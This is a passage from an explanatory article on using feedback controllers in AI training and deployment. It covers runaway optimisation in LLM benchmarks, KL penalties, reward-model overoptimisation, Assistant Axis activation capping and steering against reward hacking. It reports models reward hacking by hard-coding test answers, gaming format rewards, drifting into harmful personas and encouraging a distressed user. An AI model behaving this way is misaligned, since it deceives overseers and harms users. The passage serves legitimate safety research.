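| 10 | 0, 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 26 | 0, 20 | −4 | 284 |
| 31 | 0, 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 35 | 0, 35 | 6 | 418 |
| 45 | 0, 80 | −2 | 955 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

By the benchmark's formulas, the last of these actions earned 325 points for consumption and incurred a penalty of more than 100,000. The model kept A close to its target the whole time, so it could still do the task.

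In another benchmark, the models had to divide 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and were penalised for any imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal at every step from step 11, and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. In the last step, those units earned about 0.9 points, and the imbalance penalty was 460. They would have earned 6.3 points on the second goal. The concave rewards made balance the better choice, as Pihlakas's argument requires, but the model still favoured one goal. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved performance, though some trials still failed.

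The fourth task was to harvest a resource that regrows. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini took too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was still repeating the amounts 2, 3 and 4 long after the resource had reached its maximum.

### Runaway optimisers or repeated patterns?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble "runaway optimisers", though they say they are reporting behaviour and not identifying its cause. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on maximising when uncertain. Another is that the models' training combined objectives linearly, which would make it acceptable to neglect one objective. A third is that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions.

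The numbers from the runaway trial fit the third explanation best. From step 31, the amount for B went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and kept rising by 5, with a few interruptions, until it reached 325. The supply was unlimited, so an agent trying to consume as much as possible had no reason to start at 15 or climb slowly. A program that predicts the next item in a list would produce this sequence. The loop of 2, 3 and 4 in the harvesting task looks similar, but it led the agent to consume too little. The abstract of a later revision of *BioBlue* also proposes this hypothesis, but leaves open why the problem appears only with more than one objective.

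It is unclear how often the models fail, because neither version of BioBlue gives overall failure rates. The first version gave excerpts from failed trials, and the February 2026 revision covers only the same two models. In a forum post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect different variables. This is a good reason not to average the curves, but the researchers could still have counted the trials in which either variable ended far outside its range.

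Ten trials could also miss rarer failures. Pihlakas saw some DQN agents in the gridworlds do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. A model with that failure rate would have a 60% chance of passing all ten trials.

The forum post adds that once models "flip", they usually don't recover. This is partly because the model cannot lower a level, and in the one-variable task the random changes lower it by only 1 unit per step on average. At that rate, a deviation of 309 would take about 300 steps to disappear, but the trial lasts only 100. A model that corrected its behavior at step 31 could have stopped increasing the deviation, but it would still have finished far outside the range.

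Related work gives mixed evidence about whether this happens elsewhere. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models drifted from users' instructions over many turns. The drift settled at a stable level instead of growing without limit, much like a steady-state error, and reminders of the goal lowered that level. In the stock-trading simulations of *Inherited Goal Drift*, recent models generally resisted drift better than older ones, but many still drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. If BioBlue's failures come from repeated patterns, newer models might also avoid starting such a pattern but continue one they inherit. Researchers could test this by giving a newer model the first 31 steps of GPT-4o mini's runaway trial.

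The five questions show what these agents have in common with other regulators, and what they lack:

| | Agent trained on homeostatic reward | Language model in BioBlue |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Its own internal state | Levels that the program reports exactly |
| Who sets the reference | The designer, through the reward | The researchers, who chose the targets |
| What makes the correction | Actions it has learned, such as eating | The amounts the model writes, which can only raise a level |
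| How fast it acts | At every step, after long training | At every step |
| What happens past the limit | The agent loses reward but can carry on | The penalty grows but the trial continues |

In both columns, the agent itself corrects the variable, so nothing else brings it back when the agent's behaviour goes wrong. A separate program that compared each level with its permitted range could have stopped the runaway trial at step 10, when B was 24 units above its target, without diagnosing why the model was still consuming.

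## Feedback controllers used while training language models

The agents in the previous section had rewards that a designer could write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a cheerful story. Developers instead ask people to compare a model's answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI added a feedback controller to this process to regulate how far the language model moved from its starting version.

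### Why developers penalise distance from the start

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue story excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The training used 5,000 human choices, each selecting the best of four continuations. People then preferred the trained model's text to the original's 86 to 88% of the time.

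Those choices were all between texts that the starting model had written. A reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, so it may give high scores to nonsense. When the researchers trained a model to score highly on a classifier of positive reviews, with nothing to keep it near its starting point, it wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each reply:

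training reward = reward model's score − β × log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, ρ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the replies that the model in training writes is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(reply) × log(π(reply)/ρ(reply))

The KL divergence measures how much more probable the model now makes its own replies than the starting model did. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the starting model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the trained model says "yes" 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. At 6 nats, a typical reply is about 400 times as probable as it was under the starting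 model. Each story continuation has 24 tokens, so 6 nats is 0.25 nats per token.

With a fixed β, the model moves until the pull of the reward balances the penalty, much as the first numerical loop settled where its correction cancelled the push. A fixed β therefore doesn't hold the model at a chosen distance. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one scores a point more than the other. The best trade-off is to choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time when β is 1, and 88% of the time when β is 0.5.

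Developers therefore have to tune β. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, people rated the results poorly when β was 0 and when it was 2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) puts the best value at around 0.01 to 0.02.

### A controller that adjusts the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they instead chose a target distance and let a controller vary β:

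error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. With a target of 6 and a measured distance of 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, so the penalty rises by 2%.

| Measured KL (target 6) | Relative error | After the limit | Change in β |
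|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 5.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +2% |

The limit keeps one noisy measurement from disrupting training, but it makes the controller slow. A distance of 60 raises β by the same 2% as a distance of 9, and β takes 35 such updates to double.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller because each change in β is proportional to the error. But the changes accumulate, so it is closer to the integral correction described in the opening section, and it can overshoot.

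In a test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through a run with an adaptive controller, because the model had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty for doing so outweighed the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also describes training with an adaptive controller, but the researchers discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, having found that larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

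### Oscillating safety penalties

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found integral control in a standard method for limiting how much harm an agent does while it learns. Their simulated robots earned reward for reaching goals and incurred a cost for touching hazards. The designer sets a limit on the average cost per run, and the algorithm maximises reward minus λ times cost. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes after each round of training:

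new λ = λ + gain × (cost − limit), but never below zero

Because λ is a running sum, it keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, so the cost drops well below the limit. λ then falls until the cost climbs over the limit again.

Stooke and colleagues added proportional and derivative terms. Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost in three successive rounds is 80, 60 and 50. With only an integral gain of 0.1, the penalty weight λ is 3, 4 and 4, so it is still at its highest when the cost reaches the limit. Adding a proportional gain of 1 makes λ 33, 14 and 4, so the penalty starts strong and eases off before the cost can undershoot.

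The usual method made the cost oscillate or overshoot in most of the environments tested. In all four environments where it was compared with the proportional-integral version, the proportional term reduced the total amount by which the cost exceeded its limit over training. This held across a wide range of integral gains below 0.1. A high integral gain also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In the example given for the derivative term, it removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

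This controller is closer to a safe operating envelope than the KL controller. Since λ can't fall below zero, nothing pushes a robot's cost back up when it is below the limit. In the improved version, the running sum can't fall below zero either, so a long safe period doesn't delay the response to a later violation, which avoids one form of windup. But the limit applies to an average, so a robot can comply with it and still hit hazards.

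### When the distance is right and the model is worse

A controller can hold the KL divergence exactly at its target while the model gets worse at its task. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained and tested smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model to score highly on a smaller reward model and checked its answers with the gold model.

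The smaller model's score kept rising as the language model moved away from its start, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The table uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4. Its learned reward rises in proportion to d, roughly as it did in the experiments.

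| KL (nats) | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 144 | 12.0 | 0.07 |

True quality peaks at 20, but the controller can't find that peak because it doesn't measure true quality. A target of 6 would stop the model short of its best quality, while a target of 100 would hold it steady after it had lost more than half of its improvement.

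Adding a KL penalty did not improve the curve in Gao and colleagues' runs either. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, so the rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model.

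The safe distance also depends on how many human comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of that number, so doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the theory well. However, they picked or reweighted replies from an existing model and have not yet tested the rule by training one.

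KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous, and training raises the chance that the model complies from 1% to 100%. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 4.6 nats, but the average over all prompts is only about 0.005. A controller with a target of 6 would barely respond to the change.

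Ziegler and colleagues had an accident of this kind when a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then favored text that would get the lowest human ratings but still read naturally. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

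### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Training on human preferences still typically includes a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But much recent training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program compares each answer with the correct one, so there is no reward model to exploit and less reason to keep the model close to its starting point. Recipes for this kind of training mostly give the penalty a fixed strength or omit it.

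*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe, has no KL penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as the default. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other recipes that drop the penalty, and gives two reasons. In tests for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the penalty seemed unnecessary and kept the model's answers from growing longer, as they tend to when a model learns to reason at length. In tests for Skywork-OR1, it held the model back. The penalty worked as a regulator, but its set-point was the model that the researchers were trying to improve on. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), in the second stage of training the penalty pulled the model back until the KL divergence was close to zero, and the model's score on competition mathematics levelled off.

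In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, dropping the penalty easily caused training to collapse, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The model also gamed rewards computed by a program. It sometimes filled in the required format but left the reasoning blank, and adding a reward for length led to more blank sections.

Some recipes are in between. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large Chinese model, varies the penalty by subject and finds that mathematics can benefit from a weak one or none. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning slows. Each replacement moves the set-point and brings the measured distance back towards zero, so the penalty no longer limits how far the model can move from its original version. A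 monitor that used only the latest reference would miss this drift, just as it would miss the drift in the slow loop that kept doubling its own limit.

*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a feedback controller during training to regulate the entropy, or spread, of a model's next-token probabilities. Entropy tends to fall during training, and a model with too little of it stops trying new approaches. Learning from answers that score above average lowers entropy, and learning from answers that score below average raises it, so the controller changes the weight of each group. With a target entropy of 0.1 and a first measurement of 0.05, it gives the above-average answers a weight of 0.95 and the below-average answers a weight of 1.05. To limit side effects, it reweights only tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 95%.

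When the answers came from a slightly older copy of the model, proportional control left a steady-state error, and adding an integral term removed it. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 49.3% without the controller, 52.2% with proportional control and 54.7% with both terms. The researchers still had to choose the target by hand, and the controller improved mathematical accuracy rather than making the model's behaviour safer.

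### What remains after training

| | KL controller | Safety penalty | Entropy controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Distance from the starting model | Average cost of touching hazards | Spread of next-token probabilities |
| Who sets the reference | Researchers choose a target | Researchers choose a limit | Researchers choose a target |
| What makes the correction | A stronger or weaker penalty on distance | A stronger or weaker penalty on cost | New weights for successes and failures |
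| How fast it acts | At most 2% per update | Every round of training | Every training step |
| What happens past the limit | The penalty grows and training continues | The penalty grows and training continues | The weights shift and training continues |

All three controllers act by changing how training adjusts the model's weights, so they stop working when training ends. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm, for example, returns the trained agent without λ. The agent may have learned to avoid hazards, but if it meets a new kind of hazard and its cost rises, no penalty rises in response.

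A developer could keep the starting model and continue measuring the KL divergence after release. But with both models' weights fixed, the average divergence would change only if users sent different prompts. To correct the model, the developer would have to retrain it or add a regulator that acts while it runs.

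## Regulating a language model's internal activations

A regulator that acts while a language model runs needs something to measure, such as the model's activations. Each layer computes thousands of these numbers, far too many to regulate one by one. Researchers therefore choose a direction, a list with one number for each activation in the layer, and measure how far the activations extend along it. The result is a single number called the projection.

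The projection of a model's activations onto a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the activations were (3, 4) and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the projection would be 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Adding twice the direction to the activations gives (4.2, 5.6) and raises the projection to 7. Changing activations like this to change a model's behaviour is called steering. A projection is worth regulating only if it tracks a behaviour that people care about.

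### From 275 roles to one direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they wrote five instructions telling the model to play it, and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another language model judged whether each reply was fully, partly or not at all in role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the replies that were in role, so that each role became a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

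Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions along which such points differ most. In all three models, the main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary replies, given without an assigned role, were almost at the consultants' end of this direction but much nearer the middle on each of the next nine.

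The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across all fully played roles. The higher the projection of the model's activations onto this axis, the closer the model is to its default persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) later built a similar axis in much the same way, from replies to 40 neutral prompts.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour as well as reflecting it. When Qwen was asked to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The axis also has some meaning before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been trained to predict text. Steering towards the assistant end made these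 models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user to see how the projection changes during a conversation. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The projection stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users weren't trying to break the model's rules. The researchers call this movement away from the default "persona drift".

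Messages such as requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near its default. Other kinds led to low projections, including messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked it to write in a particular voice, or disclosed the user's emotional distress.

A model that has drifted far from its default is more likely to do harm. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. They tried 440 harmful requests after each of 2,750 openings. The projection during the opening had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers that followed. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

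Distance from the assistant correlates only moderately with harmful answers because it doesn't determine which role the model has taken on. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A regulator that holds the projection steady therefore controls only a proxy for harmfulness, and will treat both roles alike.

### Does drift accumulate?

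Lu and colleagues tested how well each user message predicted the projection of the model's next reply. The latest message predicted the projection itself well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change in projection since the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. These results suggest that the projection depends more on the latest message than on a gradual drift, in which each troubling message would add to the effect of the earlier ones and a regulator would have to undo the total.

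A small example shows why these two figures are evidence against accumulation. Suppose some messages lower the projection by 3 and others have no effect. One hypothetical model responds only to the latest message, while another adds up the effects of all messages so far.

| Turn | Pull of the message | Position, latest message only | Change | Position, all pulls added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
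| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +3 | −6 | 0 |

In the first model, a message with a pull of 3 always leads to a position of −3, but the change in position may be −3 or 0. In the second, the same message always produces the same change, but the position also depends on everything before it. The real models look much more like the first, because their drift is mostly a response to a disturbance that is still present rather than a sum of past errors.

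In one test conversation, the researchers instructed Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and its projection dropped at once. Later the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection rose back into the assistant's range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

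The latest message does not explain 23 to 47% of the variation in position, and earlier turns may account for some of that. More importantly, the latest message depends on the conversation so far. In another test, a simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering an AI's consciousness. Qwen encouraged them, and their messages became more extreme. Error can accumulate in such a loop even if the model responds only to the latest message, because the user remembers and reacts to what the model wrote.

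A regulator inside the model may not need a memory of past errors. It can correct each reply as the model writes it, but it can't wait for the disturbance to pass, because a distressed user may keep writing distressed messages for hours.

### A floor under the projection

Lu and colleagues designed such a regulator and called it activation capping. For each token, it changes the activations h at a chosen layer as follows:

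h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the limit. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for the projection. Suppose τ is 5 and the projection is 3. The smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, and subtracting −2 times v adds 2 units along the axis, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

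This is negative feedback on the current input. The regulator measures the model's activations and applies a correction equal to the shortfall. It leaves no error along the axis at that layer because it changes the measured quantity directly, whereas a furnace takes time to warm a room. The regulator does nothing until the projection is below the floor, while barrier-based steering also limits how fast a system may approach an edge.

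The researchers had to choose a floor and the layers at which to apply it. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 earlier replies, some from the default assistant and some in role. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. The floor had useful effects only when they applied it at several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen (46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 in Llama (56 to 71).

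The floor was set at the 25th percentile, which is close to the default assistant's average projection, so it is nearer the middle of normal behaviour than the edge of a safe range. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the method as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. But if the activations of ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, a floor at that average will raise about half of them even when nothing has gone wrong, though the corrections may be small.

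### What capping changed

The researchers tested the effect on safety with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a persona produced them at most 4.5% of the time. With the best settings, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Anthropic's summary gives a lower figure of roughly 50%.

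Even a 60% cut would leave a rate of 26 to 35%, many times the rate without a persona. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same prompts, so the best setting may look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

Four standard tests showed no loss of ability overall:

| Test | What it measures | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
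| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

None of the four tests measures how well a model writes fiction or plays a character on request. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that lowered the projection, so a novelist who wants a convincing villain might notice the cap more than these scores suggest.

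The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on. In one, a user had become attached to Llama, withdrawn from other people and eventually written of leaving the world behind. Llama originally endorsed this, but with the cap it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In the conversation about inside information, the capped Qwen still played the broker but refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives.

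In these replays, the user's messages were unchanged from the original conversation. This makes the comparison fair, since both versions of the model faced the same disturbances, but it leaves out the feedback loop through the user. A real person who received calmer replies might not have written the later messages.

Capping edits the same number it measures, so it could make the projection look normal without changing the model's behaviour, like the worker who held the thermometer under a cold tap. In these replays and on the test prompts, the researchers judged the text as well as the projection, and showed that behaviour changed too. But many harmful answers got through with the projection at or above its floor, so a normal reading does not guarantee safe behaviour.

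A developer who used the projection to monitor a capped model would also have to read it before the correction, because afterwards it can never be below the floor at a capped layer. The size of the correction might be a better warning sign, just as the strain on the fasting volunteers showed in their shrinking glycogen while their blood sugar stayed steady.

### The same floor in other languages

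Later researchers have reproduced the axis but found that the floor does not transfer well. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B using 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction.

They then translated everything into 30 other languages and repeated the process in each. The similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Steering towards the assistant still worked outside English. In a test with nine languages and a well-known role-play prompt, it reduced the rate of clear help with harmful requests from 51% to 23%.

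The result for capping is more worrying, because the model's average default state lies below Lu and colleagues' floor in all 30 languages other than English. The cap would not change the average English state, which lies above the floor. But if a Swahili speaker asked an ordinary question, the cap would constantly correct the model, pushing it along a direction that fits Swahili poorly. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap in these languages, so its effect on the replies is unknown. They suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language and caution that no human checked the translations.

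Another limitation of the axis is that it measures movement away from the default persona, not which other persona the model expresses, as *Social Priors* (2026) points out. The study examined how descriptions of AI users affect a model's willingness to trust and cooperate, and measured how much money models transferred to a partner. Capping Qwen 3 32B did not remove the difference in transfers under study, which was 2.26 with the cap and 1.77 without it. Preventing a particular kind of behaviour may require a direction for that behaviour.

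### A ceiling on cheating

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built such a direction for reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing what the test was meant to check. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose tests they had corrupted so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. The model cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted versions.

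The researchers compared the model's activations while it was planning to cheat with its activations while it was declining to. The difference gave them a direction, and they put a ceiling on the projection along it:

h ← h − v · max(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

These ceilings reduced cheating to 3% or lower without a significant loss in ability. The researchers had noticed that the projection was especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. A limit that acts immediately at each token suits such brief spikes better than a correction based on a long average.

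Two comparisons make the result less impressive. Adding written principles against cheating to the prompt cut cheating to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks, which is plausible given the evidence on goal drift. The best result came from a constant push with no limit, along a direction they had optimised for the purpose, which reduced cheating to zero and raised the share of original problems solved to 82%. Intervening only when necessary is therefore not always better than a well-chosen constant correction.

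The researchers had to recalibrate the thresholds again when they moved from programming to questions in ordinary language, because the activations had a different distribution. They set aside 91 of their 400 examples to choose the new thresholds. They tested only one model.

### Steering as proportional control

The most common form of steering adds a constant vector to a model's activations. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method using control theory. To make a model less toxic, for instance, a researcher collects one set of prompts that lead to acceptable text and another that leads to toxic text, then averages each set's activations at each layer and subtracts the toxic average from the acceptable one. The steering vector is this difference multiplied by a fixed strength.

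In control terms, the acceptable average is the set-point, the toxic average is the measured value, and the difference between them is the error. The correction is proportional to the error, so this is a proportional controller. The layers take the place of time, and the controller can correct the activations again after each layer transforms them.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a controller leaves a steady-state error. A version with one dimension shows why. Let e(k) be the average error at layer k and u(k) the correction there:

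e(k+1) = a · (e(k) − u(k)) + w

The number a describes how much the layer stretches or shrinks whatever error remains. The disturbance w arises because prompts differ from one another. If a layer stretches the error more for prompts that already have a large one, for example, the average error grows by more than the average stretch would suggest. With a correction of p times the error, the error settles at:

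e = w / (1 − a(1 − p))

If a is 0.9 and w is 1, a gain p of 0.5 leaves an error of 1.8. A gain of 1 cancels the whole measured error at every layer but still leaves an error of 1, because the next layer adds its own disturbance after the correction. Higher gains reduce the error further, but the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 2.1, before the error falls to one half. The first numerical loop has the same limit.

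This may also explain why capping had to act at several layers. Raising the projection to the minimum at one layer does not correct what the next layer adds.

Nguyen and colleagues propose PID steering, which adds integral and derivative terms. These make the steering vector at each layer also depend on the sum of the errors at all earlier layers and on the latest change in the error. If the error in the example starts at 4 and p is 0.5, proportional steering alone leaves an error of 1.82 after eight layers. Adding a tenth of the running sum cuts this to 0.02, though the error goes slightly below zero at the next layer. The derivative term limits this overshoot, and the researchers prove that it never makes the first overshoot larger.

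The proof assumes that each layer's effect on the error is approximately linear and that the gains are small enough for the loop to be stable. The integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a correction passing through the layer can reach. In a model with thousands of dimensions, some of the disturbance may lie outside that part and remain uncorrected.

### Less toxic text

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They used a classifier and a larger language model to evaluate the results separately. The proportional method in the table, the strongest they compared, recalculates the error at each layer after correcting the layers before it.

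| Share of toxic replies | Gemma 2 2B, classifier | Gemma 2 2B, model as judge | Llama 3 8B, classifier | Llama 3 8B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 13.42% | 5.80% | 15.00% |
| Proportional | 0.68% | 3.23% | 1.21% | 5.09% |
| PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 0.72% | 4.36% |

PID steering had the lowest toxicity in every column, about an eighth of the original by the classifier's measure, but the proportional method alone achieved 90 to 97% of that reduction. The extra gain is also small compared with the variation over ten runs. On Gemma, for example, the classifier's figures are 0.68 ± 0.21 for the proportional method and 0.51 ± 0.21 for PID. The consistency across columns suggests that the improvement is real, but eliminating the steady-state error reduced toxicity much less than proportional steering did.

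The controller slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama. In tests of different gains on Gemma, most of the integral term's benefit came from raising its gain from 0 to 0.05. Higher values added little and could make the results unstable, though a small derivative term helped prevent this.

### Is the loop closed on the actual input?

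PID steering, which the researchers describe as a closed loop, uses feedback only to prepare its steering vectors. The program takes example prompts collected in advance, steers them at one layer, measures the average error that remains at the next layer, and uses this to calculate the next correction. The model then adds the same vectors to its activations whatever the user writes.

Suppose the target is a projection of 5 and the undesirable examples averaged 3, so the stored correction is 2. A new prompt that also produces 3 ends up at 5, as intended. A more extreme prompt that produces 1 reaches only 3, and a harmless one already at 6 goes to 8. Capping with a floor of 5 would raise the first two prompts to 5 and leave the third at 6.

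In use, then, PID steering is closer to feedforward, with a forecast based on past examples. It resembles the car in the opening section whose controller set the throttle for 65 mph without using the speedometer. Feedback helped to set the steering, but it no longer adjusts the steering for each new prompt. The guarantee about steady-state error therefore applies to the average over the examples, and a new user's prompt may be far from that average.

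This criticism doesn't apply to directional ablation, another method that Nguyen and colleagues analyse. It removes whatever component the current activations have along a chosen direction, so the size of its correction depends on the input.

Treating layers as time also has limits. A thermostat acts on the same room for as long as necessary. A model's layers are all different and their number is fixed, so a token may reach the last layer before the error has settled. One of the researchers' demonstrations used an untrained model with 150 layers, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.3 70B, although they also showed the effect in a trained model with 3 billion weights. In *Many Are My Names*, the effect of steering on the activations did not simply grow or fade from layer to layer, and its pattern depended on where the researchers intervened.

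PID steering's running sum covers only the model's layers, but the changes that matter most to a user happen across tokens and turns. The sum is calculated before the conversation begins, so it will not grow if the model's replies get steadily worse over an hour.

A constant push that is safe for one reply can become harmful over a long conversation. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards particular concepts over 20 turns. With a constant push, the share of replies that were both fluent and related to the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model became stuck in repetition. The model reuses stored results from earlier in the conversation, which already contain the push, so its effects may accumulate.

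### A floor compared with a set-point

A regulator could also hold the projection at a single value, correcting deviations in either direction. For the Assistant Axis, this would push the model towards role-play whenever it was more like the assistant than usual, with no benefit to safety. A floor avoids this by correcting the projection only when it falls too low. The same reasoning favours a ceiling for cheating, because raising a low projection would push the model towards cheating.

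Some methods combine a one-sided limit with a target. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tried two in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Both act only if the projection is below a threshold. One moves it to a fixed target above the threshold, while the other reflects it across the threshold, so a projection 2 units below ends up 2 units above. The table compares them with the other methods, using a threshold of 5.

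| Method | Starts at 1 | Starts at 4 | Starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
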